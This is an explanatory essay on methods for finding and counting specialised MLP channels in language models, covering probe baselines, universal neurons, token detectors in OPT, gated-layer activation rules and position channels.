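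A shift breaks every link between channel and label, including indirect ones, so it can't show which of two overlapping labels a channel tracks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* addresses a similar problem for whole hidden states rather than single channels. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

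The same method would work for a channel that seems to respond to a common opening word. If the word labels are shuffled among tokens at the same position in different texts, a channel that tracks only position keeps its score, because each position keeps its share of the word's occurrences. Any drop in the score after shuffling reflects something beyond position. The shuffle can't help if every text opens with the same word, because it changes nothing at position one.

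**Control tasks** address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context, and kept each tag about as common as in the real data. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

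A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on real tags, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on random ones. Its selectivity was therefore only 4.5, and it could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and on real tags by only 0.1 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), plausibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

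Researchers have since disputed the logic of this baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that a control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the best control model only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison even though other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey, still presents selectivity as the standard check and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

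The objection is hard to answer when the label is token identity. A control task measures how well a probe can recognise words, which is what a token channel is supposed to do, so a high control score would be part of the finding. Memorisation is also much less of a danger with one channel, because a single threshold can't store thousands of word-tag pairs. The remaining risk is that the best of many channels may match the label by chance. For a label such as "plural noun", one could draw random sets of words with the same total frequency as the plural nouns, find the best channel for each set, and check whether the best plural channel scores higher.

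An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of a score doesn't come from training. For token identity, this baseline can be strong. If we ignore position signals and attention, only the current token's embedding reaches the channels in the first MLP layer of an untrained model. Each channel then has one fixed activation for each of the 50,000 vocabulary entries, and one entry has the highest. A threshold just below that value gives a single-channel probe with perfect precision and recall for that token, even on held-out text. The correlation is lower, at roughly 0.2 for a token that makes up 1 in 1,000, because the channel is also active for about half the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang regard control tasks as a complement to random baselines, and they cite an earlier finding that reducing the probe's training data helps to tell trained representations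 from random ones.

A random rotation replaces a layer's channels with the same number of random mixtures of them, and the search is then repeated. This keeps everything the layer has learned but removes the channel axes. Suppose a layer has 3,072 standardised, uncorrelated channels, and one of them matches a label perfectly. A random mixture correlates with the label at around $1/\sqrt{3072} = 0.018$, and the best of 3,072 mixtures at about 0.065, so rotation lowers the best score from 1 to 0.065. If the label is instead spread evenly over all the channels, each channel correlates with it at 0.018, and rotation raises the best score to about 0.065. Comparing the two searches shows whether the label is aligned with the channel axes. Both searches pick the best of 3,072 candidates, so both scores include the effect of lucky selection.

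### Channels that recur across training runs

The largest use of that baseline is in *Universal Neurons*. Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-2 medium, which differed only in the random seed of their training, on 100 million tokens of varied text. They then computed the Pearson correlation between every channel of the first copy and every channel of the other four, to test whether a channel has a counterpart in another copy that is active on the same inputs. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) had already used correlations between networks to pick out important neurons without labels.

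For channel $i$ of the first copy, let $r_{i,m}$ be its highest correlation with any channel of copy $m$. Let $r^{\text{rot}}_{i,m}$ be its highest correlation with any random mixture, after multiplying the activations of each layer of copy $m$ by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues average the difference over the other four copies and call the result the excess correlation:

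$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(r_{i,m} - r^{\text{rot}}_{i,m}\big)$$

If a channel's best matches in the four models are 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, and its best match after rotation is always 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55.

They call a channel universal if the excess is above 0.5, though they concede that this threshold, like any other, is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 channels passed, or about 1.3%. The same procedure gave 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family, and 4.16% for GPT-2 small. With 100 million tokens, sampling noise cannot plausibly explain an excess of 0.5. The matches were also fairly consistent across copies of the model. A channel's best-match correlation differed between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring copies by an average of 0.049 over all channels and 0.105 over the universal ones. The best match usually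 came from a similar depth in the network.

This calculation compares channels with each other and uses no labels, so 1.3% is not an estimate of how many channels track position or token identity. A channel could recur in all five models and still respond to a mixture that nobody can name. Another could cleanly detect a word in one model while the other four models spread that word over several channels.

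Gurnee and colleagues used labels only after finding the universal channels, to sort them into families with several hundred automated tests. Many had a recognisable role, including channels for single letters and for absolute position. Before the nonlinearity, a universal channel's values are also typically negative with occasional large positive ones, as one would expect of a detector for something rare. The values of other channels tend to follow a bell curve.

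The percentages would probably be lower for less similar models, because five seeds of one architecture trained on the same data are the easiest case for finding counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow. The higher figure for GPT-2 small would fit that, but three models are too few to confirm it. All three have at most a few hundred million parameters and use plain GELU layers, so the counts may not hold for the gated layers of current models. De Varda and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 12 models doesn't test this, because it matched coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP channels.

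### Two thirds of channels can pass a test

A far larger share of channels can pass a test that requires only a statistically significant difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They grouped words into bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, then had the models copy a word from earlier in an artificial sequence whose words all came from the same band. For each channel, they used a one-way analysis of variance to compare the differences between the bands' average values (before the nonlinearity) with the variation inside each band. Averaged over layers, between 62% and 68% of channels differed across bands at $p < 0.01$, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

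So most channels are related to word frequency, but this doesn't show that they mainly track it. The paper gives no effect size for this result, and the test can detect very small effects. With 225 sequences in each of four frequency bands (the size of the study's test sets), a channel passes once the band accounts for about 1.3% of its variance. With larger samples, the threshold is even lower.

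The embeddings might also explain such widespread differences. Using only the embeddings, a linear classifier could tell the study's five word-frequency bands apart with 46% to 54% accuracy, against 20% by chance. The residual stream therefore carries frequency information before the first MLP layer, and even a channel with random input weights might show a difference between bands. Running the same analysis of variance on an untrained MLP layer that takes the trained embeddings as input would show how many channels pass the test for this reason.

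The paper's main experiments are evidence against separate processing for common and rare words. Makou and colleagues extracted a circuit for each frequency band, meaning a small set of connections between model components that is sufficient for the copying task. The circuits looked different, but connections selected for only one band improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The circuits treated each MLP layer as a single unit, so the experiments don't show whether individual channels within a layer specialise by frequency. Claiming that they do would require each channel's precision and recall for a given band, or at least the share of its variance that frequency explains.

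### A good probe can hide a bad choice of channels

Many studies use a probe twice, first to rank channels by importance and then to show that the top few predict the label. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the second step can't validate the first. Their "neurons" are dimensions of the 768-dimensional word representations from M-BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual transformers, rather than MLP channels, but the problem is general.

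They compared three rankings of neurons. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second, Gaussian, adds neurons one at a time according to how much they help a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. The third, Probeless, requires no training and adds up the absolute differences between the mean activations for every pair of label values. They then combined rankings and probes freely, and included random and reversed rankings.

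In about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, every proper ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than it, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with random or lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with its highest-ranked ones. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was the better one, and its lower selectivity suggests that it was memorising words. In other cases, its assumption about the distribution of the activations failed and the linear probe did better. For small sets of neurons, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

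A fair test of a ranking keeps the probe fixed and changes only the neurons. This is fairly easy with single-channel probes, since every channel gets the same kind of threshold. The provably optimal search in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* partly addresses Antverg and Belinkov's concern, because for small $k$ it prevents a good classifier from compensating for a poor selection of neurons.

Rankings can also be compared with each other without any probe. In one layer of M-BERT, Probeless's rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, while two random sets of 100 from the layer's 768 would share about 13. Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings by probe accuracy. It did better when Antverg and Belinkov altered the selected neurons and looked at which words the model then predicted, so the neurons that best help a probe predict a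 label are not necessarily the ones the model relies on.

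## Counting channels that respond to particular tokens

Any channel that has some relation to a label, however weak, can pass a significance test, so counting specialised channels requires a minimum for both precision and recall. The main count of this kind is in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, where Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of openly available models from 2022 with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

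OPT's MLP layers use ReLU, which returns exact zeros, so researchers can count a channel as active whenever its activation isn't zero, without choosing a threshold. The researchers ran the models on more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. They needed only the activations, so a single GPU could run even the 66B model, one layer at a time.

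### The detector rule

A token detector is a channel that is active if and only if the current token belongs to a small group, regardless of the tokens before it. Voita and colleagues tested each channel in three steps.

1. Keep the channel if one to five vocabulary entries account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. List the entries for which the channel is active at 95% or more of their occurrences.
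3. Accept the channel as a detector if the listed entries together account for at least 95% of its activations.

Step 2 requires 95% recall for every entry on the list, and step 3 requires 95% precision for the list as a whole. The token that marks the beginning of a text doesn't count, because it accounts for most of the activations in many channels.

Suppose a channel is active 1,000 times: 600 times at " school", 250 at "School", 100 at " schools" and 50 elsewhere. (The space before a word is part of the token.) If the channel is active at nearly every occurrence of all three tokens, it counts as a detector. But if " schools" occurs 200 times in the data, the channel's recall for that token is only 50%, so the token is removed from the list. The other two tokens account for only 85% of the activations, which is too few, so the channel does not count as a detector.

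The final list can have more than five entries, because step 1 only requires that five be enough to reach 95%. In layer 10 of the 66B model, one detector responds to eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself", and another to seven forms of "school", including "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Most lists contain variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, ending or leading space, so a detector usually responds to a word rather than to a single vocabulary entry.

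The study has no chance baseline for this rule, but for common tokens the chance level is practically zero. A channel active at a random 1% of tokens has a recall of about 1% for every common token. Channels in an untrained ReLU model would also fail the rule, because each would be active for about half the vocabulary, and no five entries make up 95% of the tokens that activate it.

The published rule is weakest for rare tokens because it sets no minimum number of occurrences. A channel that is active exactly once in 5 million tokens, at a token that occurs nowhere else in the data, passes with perfect precision and recall. Such coincidences may add some detectors to the count, but they can't explain most of them, because they would not produce lists of variants such as "weather", " weather" and " Weather".

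The loophole is wider for sequences of three tokens, or trigrams. Voita and colleagues allowed up to 50 trigrams in step 1 and kept both 95% conditions. Most trigrams are rare, and a channel that is active at 30 places, each with a trigram that occurs only once in the data, passes automatically. The number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters, which the researchers interpret as a qualitative difference between larger and smaller models. But channels in larger models are active less often, and without a minimum count, this alone could produce part of the jump.

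### 5,351 out of 2.4 million

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, or 0.23% of its channels. It has 64 layers with 36,864 channels each, 2,359,296 in total, according to its Hugging Face configuration file (*opt-66b / config.json*).

The denominator should arguably be smaller, because the search for detectors covered the lower half of each model and many channels there were never active. The 5,351 detectors are 0.45% of the channels in 32 layers. Even if 70% of the lower half were inactive throughout, detectors would be only about 1.5% of the rest.

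Together, though, these channels cover more than 10,000 of the vocabulary's 50,272 entries, or about a fifth. No single layer covers more than 1,500. Most of the entries a layer covers have no detector in any lower layer, so different layers seem to cover different parts of the vocabulary. The implications for ordinary text are unclear because the study counts each entry equally regardless of how often it occurs, so the pronoun "he" has the same weight as an obscure surname.

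The number of detectors grows with model size, but so does the number of channels. *μ-MoE* (2025) lists the dimensions of every OPT model. The smallest has 12 layers of 3,072 channels, or 36,864 in total, and the 66B model has that many in each of its 64 layers. The larger model would therefore need 64 times as many detectors just to have the same share of channels as detectors.

Separate evidence suggests that channels in larger models really are narrower. In the largest models, a substantial proportion of the active channels in the lower half pass step 1, which means one to five entries account for nearly all their activations. Smaller models have fewer such channels. But step 1 doesn't measure recall, so some of these channels may respond to a word only in certain contexts.

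In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rises over the early layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors even in the first layer.

### Dead channels and the 350M exception

Voita and colleagues also counted dead channels, which are never active on any text in the dataset. For this count, they extended the dataset to more than 20 million tokens, adding European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts, programming questions and other sources. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of channels are dead, or over 25,000 per layer.

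Dead channels occur only in the first half of the network, and larger models have proportionally more of them. In the layers with the most dead channels, the remaining channels are also active least often.

The researchers suggest that early layers mostly record shallow properties, such as which word is present. These properties are few enough that a wide layer can have separate channels for some of them and still have channels left over. Later layers represent a much larger range of meanings and have to spread them across all the available channels. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study doesn't test it directly.

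A channel could also appear dead because its trigger is too rare. If tokens were independent, zero activations in 20 million would be good evidence that a channel is active less than once in about 7 million tokens. The channel could still detect a word in a language missing from the sample. Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and note that it would mean even more channels have a narrow purpose.

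Unlike both smaller and larger models, the 350M model has no dead channels, and its activations aren't concentrated on a few tokens. The researchers point to the placement of normalisation, since this model normalises the stream after each attention and MLP layer, while the others do so before. That is a plausible cause, but they did not train two models that differ only in this way to check. The exception shows that training a ReLU transformer on text does not always produce token detectors.

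### Letters, commas and the word "an"

GPT-2 uses GELU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the OPT rule doesn't apply directly. In *Universal Neurons*, Gurnee and colleagues instead scored channels by how much of their variance a label explains. Among the channels that recur across training runs, the most common type responds to one particular word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. The study gives examples of this type but no total count.

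Many channels that respond to particular tokens have near duplicates. Several may respond to "on", with different strengths depending on whether it is a whole word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one. The researchers suggest that the model uses these channels to add details that don't fit in the token's embedding. Duplicates affect any count of these channels, because the OPT rule would count each one as a separate detector.

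The letter channels are a less strict kind of token channel, because they also respond weakly to tokens that begin with their letter. Gurnee and colleagues found recurring ones for 18 of the 26 letters. A ReLU channel with this behaviour would track a clear property of the current token, but it would probably fail the OPT rule, since far more than five vocabulary entries begin with any common letter.

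The comma channel would fail for another reason. It responds to the *previous* token, so the current one can be almost anything. After finding it, Gurnee and colleagues shifted all their word labels forward by one token and repeated the tests. They found many more previous-token channels, most often in layers 4 to 6. These channels appear in later layers than the current-token channels, which fits their reliance on attention.

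Other channels relate to the token that comes next. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Large. After a prompt ending with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When the tree was a lemon tree, it predicted " a". Researchers then reran the lemon prompt, replacing one channel's activation at a time with its activation from the apple prompt. Replacing only channel 892 in layer 31 restored 50% of the model's preference for " an" over " a", while replacing all the channels in that layer restored 49%.

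The link also held across about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the channel was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations the top prediction was always " an".

This channel is active at "picked", before "an" has appeared, and only if the model predicts that a word such as "apple" will follow. Calling it "the *an* channel" could therefore make it sound like a detector for the current token. Under the OPT rule, it wouldn't count as a detector for "picked", because it is inactive there when the model predicts "lemon", or for "an", because that token appears only after the channel has been active. The six "an" channels that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama are different, since they matter once "an" is the current token.

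Moving the labels one place the other way would make it possible to count next-token channels, but one would have to choose whether "next token" means the token that actually comes next or the one the model ranks first. In those 10 million tokens, " an" actually came next about 12,000 times, and GPT-2 Large ranked it first only 1,500 times. A channel active at exactly those 1,500 places would have a perfect score against the model's predictions, but its recall against the actual next tokens would be at most 12.5%.

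### Gated layers have no natural zero

*Neurons in Large Language Models* warns that its results may not carry over to activation functions other than ReLU. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo all use gated layers, and no published study seems to have counted their token detectors with a comparable rule. There are individual examples, such as a channel in Llama-3-8B that responds strongly to "Android", but they don't show how common such channels are. Gerstner and Schütze classified the channels of 12 gated models, including some from all four families, but by their weights rather than by the tokens that activate them.

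To repeat the OPT census on these models, one would first need a new definition of "active". Two simple replacements are already in use for other purposes. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) treats a channel as active if its activation is positive, and *Soft Reasoning* (2025) treats it as active if the gate's output is positive, whatever the linear input. Here is how they classify four invented cases in a SwiGLU layer, next to a rule that requires an absolute activation above 1:

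| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Positive activation | Positive gate | Absolute value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | active | active | active |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | inactive | active | active |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | active | active | inactive |
| −1.3 | 6 | −1.7 | inactive | inactive | active |

Requiring a positive activation misses the second case, in which the channel writes to the stream just as strongly as in the first. Such cases are common. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) found large positive and large negative activations about equally often in channels of Gemma 3 4B. Both simple rules also accept the third case, where the channel contributes almost nothing.

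The last case arises because Swish dips below zero for slightly negative inputs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat this region as inert, even though a model could compute with it. Gerstner and Schütze found channels where the dip clearly matters, so a count of channels shouldn't exclude it in advance.

As in the argmax test, absolute values alone aren't enough, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each channel as two units, one for each sign. At every token, they count only the units with the largest activations in the layer, typically around 50, as active. A fixed activation cutoff would not work across layers because the activation needed to make the top group in Qwen 3 grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

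A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 channels, or 20,480 units after the split. If 50 units count as active at each token, the average unit is active at 0.24% of tokens, so a random unit's recall for any common word would be about 0.24%. The 95% conditions could then stay unchanged, ideally with a minimum number of occurrences added.

But the result would depend on how many of the most active channels are listed at each token. If the list is too short, a "school" channel can be left off at some occurrences of "school" because 50 other channels happen to be more active, which lowers its recall. If the list is too long, the channel's weak responses to other words count too, which lowers its precision. With ReLU, training sets the cutoff through each channel's bias, but in a gated layer the researcher sets it, so a credible count would have to report the number of detectors at several cutoffs.

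A graded score avoids the cutoff. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines the token entropy of a hidden unit as

$$H = -\sum_{d} p_d \log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on vocabulary entry $d$. A unit that responds to a single entry has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among four entries has an entropy of $\log 4$. In a gated layer, one would again have to separate the signs first, or some of the shares could be negative. The score also reflects only one half of specialisation. A unit that is active at one in ten occurrences of "school" and nowhere else has a perfect entropy of zero, although its recall is 10%.

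Shabalin and Piotrowski came closest to a full count of gated channels, though they studied pairs of words. They took 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and trained probes to distinguish each phrase from text containing only one of its two words. Probes on channels did extremely well, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But in models with standard gated layers, the ordinary web text that most activated each selected channel contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

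The channels could distinguish "social security" from "social" or "security" alone, but they were most active on something else, another example of how balanced data can mislead.

These models may still contain token detectors despite this result. Single words are far more common than particular phrases, and Voita and colleagues found that most variants of a word share one channel. A test for an exact phrase would not give a channel credit for responding to those variants. The check also covers only the channels that the probe selected, so it could miss a cleaner detector elsewhere in the model.

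Gemma 4 26B-A4B did much better, with matches for 20.1% of phrases. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the larger number of channels. Each layer has 92,224 channels, about nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B.

The router may also contribute. It uses 8 of the 128 selectable experts for each token, so on average a channel in one of them cannot be active at 94% of tokens. This brings back something like the exact zeros of ReLU, but a channel may then look specialised partly because the router has excluded most other words. A census of such a model would have to compare each channel's precision on all text with its precision on the tokens that reach its expert.

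## Counting channels that respond to position

A channel that is active throughout the first half of every text and silent in the second half depends entirely on position. In texts of 2,048 tokens, though, its precision for any single position is at most 1 in 1,024, so it would fail the 95% rule for token detectors. Voita and colleagues used a different measure for position, which doesn't require choosing positions in advance.

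They ran the OPT models on texts of the full 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each channel, let $f_p$ be the share of texts in which it is active at position $p$, and $f$ its share over all positions. The mutual information between "active or not" and position is then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

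with $T = 2048$. *Neurons in Large Language Models* counts a channel as positional if $I$ is above 0.05.

Two channels that are each active at half of all tokens can have different values of $I$. The channel that is active only in the first half of the text has an $f_p$ of either 1 or 0, so every position contributes $\log 2$. Its $I$ is 0.69 with natural logarithms, the highest possible value for an on/off channel. A channel that is active at a random half of the tokens at every position has an $f_p$ of 0.5 throughout, the same as $f$, so both logarithms are zero and $I$ is zero.

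A channel that is active at 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second scores 0.052, which passes the threshold. A perfect detector for one position scores only 0.004 and fails, because it is active so rarely that it carries little information. Even a perfect range detector must cover at least 18 of the 2,048 positions to pass. The researchers began this search after noticing channels that are active only at the first few positions, yet a channel for exactly the first five would score 0.017 and fail. So we can't use the resulting counts to determine how many channels detect a single position.

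With a thousand texts, chance adds only about 0.0005 to an unrelated channel's mutual information score, so this bias is a minor problem here.

An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat. OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. If we ignore attention and suppose these vectors are still random and as large as the embeddings, about half of what a first-layer channel receives depends on position. Its expected score is then about 0.19, nearly four times the threshold, so almost every channel would pass. Voita and colleagues report no such baseline, so the shape of the curve of $f_p$ is better evidence. Random weights would rarely produce a channel that is active at every token in one long range and at none outside it, because the position signal would have to outweigh the signal from any word in the vocabulary.

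### Channels for ranges of positions

Voita and colleagues sorted the channels that passed by their curves.

| Type | Activity over the text |
|---|---|
| Oscillating | Switches on and off repeatedly as position increases |
| Two-sided | Always active in some range and never in another, usually with one switch between them |
| One-sided | Reaches only one of the extremes, always active or never active |
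| Other | Varies strongly with position but reaches neither extreme over a range |

The study also separates strong patterns from weak ones. A channel with a strong oscillating or two-sided pattern is almost exactly an on/off indicator for a set of positions, whatever the text. The study plots these channels by layer but gives no totals, so we can't compare their percentage with the 0.23% for token detectors.

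The clearest case is in the second layer of the 125M model, where ten channels oscillate strongly. Their active ranges look alike except that each is shifted along the text. The shifts are spaced so that every position falls in at least one channel's range and no channel is redundant. The on/off states alone can't identify every position, because ten channels have only 1,024 combinations for 2,048 positions. Distinguishing all the positions would also require the channels' exact activations.

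Other channels can supply what is missing, and a smaller example shows how. Here four channels divide up twelve positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
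| Channel D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are shifted copies of one oscillating pattern. Their combination is different at each position from 1 to 6 and then repeats. D, a two-sided channel, separates the first round from the second, so the four together identify every position. Voita and colleagues suggest that small OPT models work out a token's position this way, by combining oscillating channels with indicators for wider ranges. They didn't train a probe on those channels to measure how accurately it could recover the position.

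A test for one channel per position would find almost nothing in this example. Each channel is active at six positions, so its precision for any one of them is 17%. A one-to-one assignment can match the four channels to at most four of the twelve positions. Yet each channel carries 1 bit of information about position, while a perfect detector for one of the twelve positions would carry only 0.41 bits. The difference is greater in a real model. One channel for each of 2,048 positions would take up two thirds of a layer in the 125M model.

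### Fewer in larger models

Oscillating channels are the most common type in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, one-sided channels also replace two-sided ones. In most models, the number of position channels peaks twice, once in the first third of the layers and again, less strongly, in the rest. The 350M model, which is unusual and has no dead channels, does have position channels.

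The researchers conclude that larger models rely less on absolute position. That is plausible, but they measured one channel at a time. If a large model spread the same information over hundreds of channels, each could fall below 0.05 even though the layer still encoded position as accurately as before. A probe on all of a layer's channels together, in both small and large models, would help decide between the two explanations.

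Training time could matter too. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125M model and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had strong position channels at every stage, but oscillating ones only after 300,000 batches. They didn't test whether the larger models would develop oscillating channels with more training.

Position channels also exist outside OPT. In *Universal Neurons*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to GPT-2 and found channels with a variety of position curves, mostly in the first three layers. Many recur in models trained from different random seeds, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. They are slightly puzzling because GPT-2 already learns a vector for each position, and that vector could have included whatever a pure position channel writes to the stream.

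### Position or the start of a document?

If every sample starts at the beginning of a document, a channel that responds to typical opening content will look positional. An encyclopedia article, for example, begins with a title and a definition, and a program often begins with a list of the libraries it uses. Suppose a channel is active at 80% of the first 200 tokens of computer code and nowhere else. If a third of the texts are code, the channel's score over all texts is 0.064, which passes the threshold.

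The remedy is to draw the curve separately for each kind of text and require the curves to agree. This channel's curve would be at 80% early in code but at zero throughout Wikipedia and the mathematics problems. Voita and colleagues cite such agreement when they attribute the strong patterns to position alone. Agreement is especially convincing for oscillating channels, because it is hard to think of content that comes and goes at the same positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

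Agreement across domains is weaker evidence that a channel tracks position when its curve simply falls or rises. In every domain, later tokens have more context, which usually helps a model predict better. A channel that tracks the model's uncertainty could therefore decline along the text in all three domains without tracking position. Starting the samples in the middle of documents would remove the titles but not this effect.

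In a model with learned position vectors, one can test whether a channel tracks the position number or the amount of context by giving the same 500-token text the vectors for positions 1,001 to 1,500 instead of 1 to 500. A channel that tracks the position number will change, and one that tracks the amount of context should mostly stay the same. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) uses a similar shift during training, giving each text a random starting position so that content and position aren't correlated.

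### Position without a position vector

Voita and colleagues trained a second 125M model with no positional encoding. It still developed many strong position channels, but none oscillated after the same 300,000 batches.

Such a model can learn about position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as the causal mask. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. At position $n$, the start token gets a share of $1/n$. If the head writes that share to the stream, a channel with a reader of 1 for it and a bias of −0.01 is active as long as $1/n$ is above 0.01, which is true for the first 99 positions. The result is a range detector with a single switch. An oscillating channel would need a signal that rises and falls, or several signals combined, which may be why the model lacks them. (Voita and colleagues didn't trace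 the mechanism, so this is only one way it could work.)

The same question matters for current models, because Llama and many others no longer add a position vector either. They use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside the attention layers. Before comparing two tokens, an attention head turns the query vector $q_i$ of the token at position $i$ and the key vector $k_j$ of the token at position $j$ by angles that depend on their positions. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$,

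$$(R_iq_i)^\top(R_jk_j)=q_i^\top R_{j-i}^\top k_j$$

so the comparison depends only on the distance between them. If the rotation were 10 degrees per position, positions 7 and 4 would differ by 30 degrees, and so would positions 107 and 104.

RoPE adds no position vector to the residual stream, so an MLP channel can get position information only from what attention writes there. Llama-style models still have a causal mask, so attention can supply that information through the $1/n$ weight each token gets when a head attends evenly to $n$ tokens. RoPE makes oscillating channels like those in small OPT models less likely, but it doesn't rule out range detectors.

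No published study seems to have counted individual position channels in a RoPE model. *Universal Neurons* covers several such models, all from the Pythia family, but its examples of position channels come from GPT-2. Recent work on where models store position has instead examined the residual stream as a whole, mostly in small models.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer models to predict the distance between two marked words in random sequences. One model used only absolute position vectors, and another also used RoPE. At each layer, the researchers removed either the position vectors or random vectors of the same length. Without RoPE, removing the position vectors consistently did more damage than removing random ones. With RoPE, this difference disappeared after layer 2, so the model had stopped relying on the input position vectors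 by then. It could still have carried position in some other form, and the task is very different from processing ordinary text.

Lequeu and colleagues trained six-layer encoders, models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, on English web text. They then used a linear probe to predict each token's position in a 512-token text from its hidden state. They measured the probe's success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that it accounts for.

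With learned position vectors, $R^2$ was as high as 0.99 in the early layers and stayed above 0.8 until the last layer, where it fell sharply. With RoPE, it was between 0.06 and 0.32. An $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 15 positions. At 0.32, the error is 122 positions, not much better than the 148 from always guessing the middle.

A channel that is active exactly in the first half of the text would by itself give a linear probe an $R^2$ of 0.75. If the RoPE encoders had such a channel, and it wrote to the stream strongly enough for the probe to pick up, their scores should have been much higher. They could still contain a perfect detector for the first 20 positions, since that would give an $R^2$ of only 0.11.

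The RoPE encoders did much better when the probe had to predict how far a token was through its own sentence or line. $R^2$ was 0.29 in the first layer and between 0.50 and 0.73 in the others. A RoPE model might therefore have channels that track position within the sentence. These channels would have close to zero mutual information with absolute position, because sentences begin at different places in different texts.

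The same may not be true of Llama. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because they have no causal mask from which to infer position. Llama has one, so it may hold more information about absolute position than the encoders do. It may also hold less about progress through a sentence, because the mask hides where the sentence will end.

### The first token

Position one is a special case in RoPE models too. Mingjie Sun and colleagues coined the term "massive activations" in 2024 for extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they found that these values occur at the starting position regardless of the input, or at delimiter tokens, depending on the model.

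A few MLP channels produce these values in the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examined seven Llama and Qwen models. In each, the values first appear in the output of one or two early MLP layers, such as the second in Llama 2 7B and the seventh in Qwen3 8B. They persist through most of the network because later layers add amounts typically hundreds or thousands of times smaller. One or more of the last layers then cancel them.

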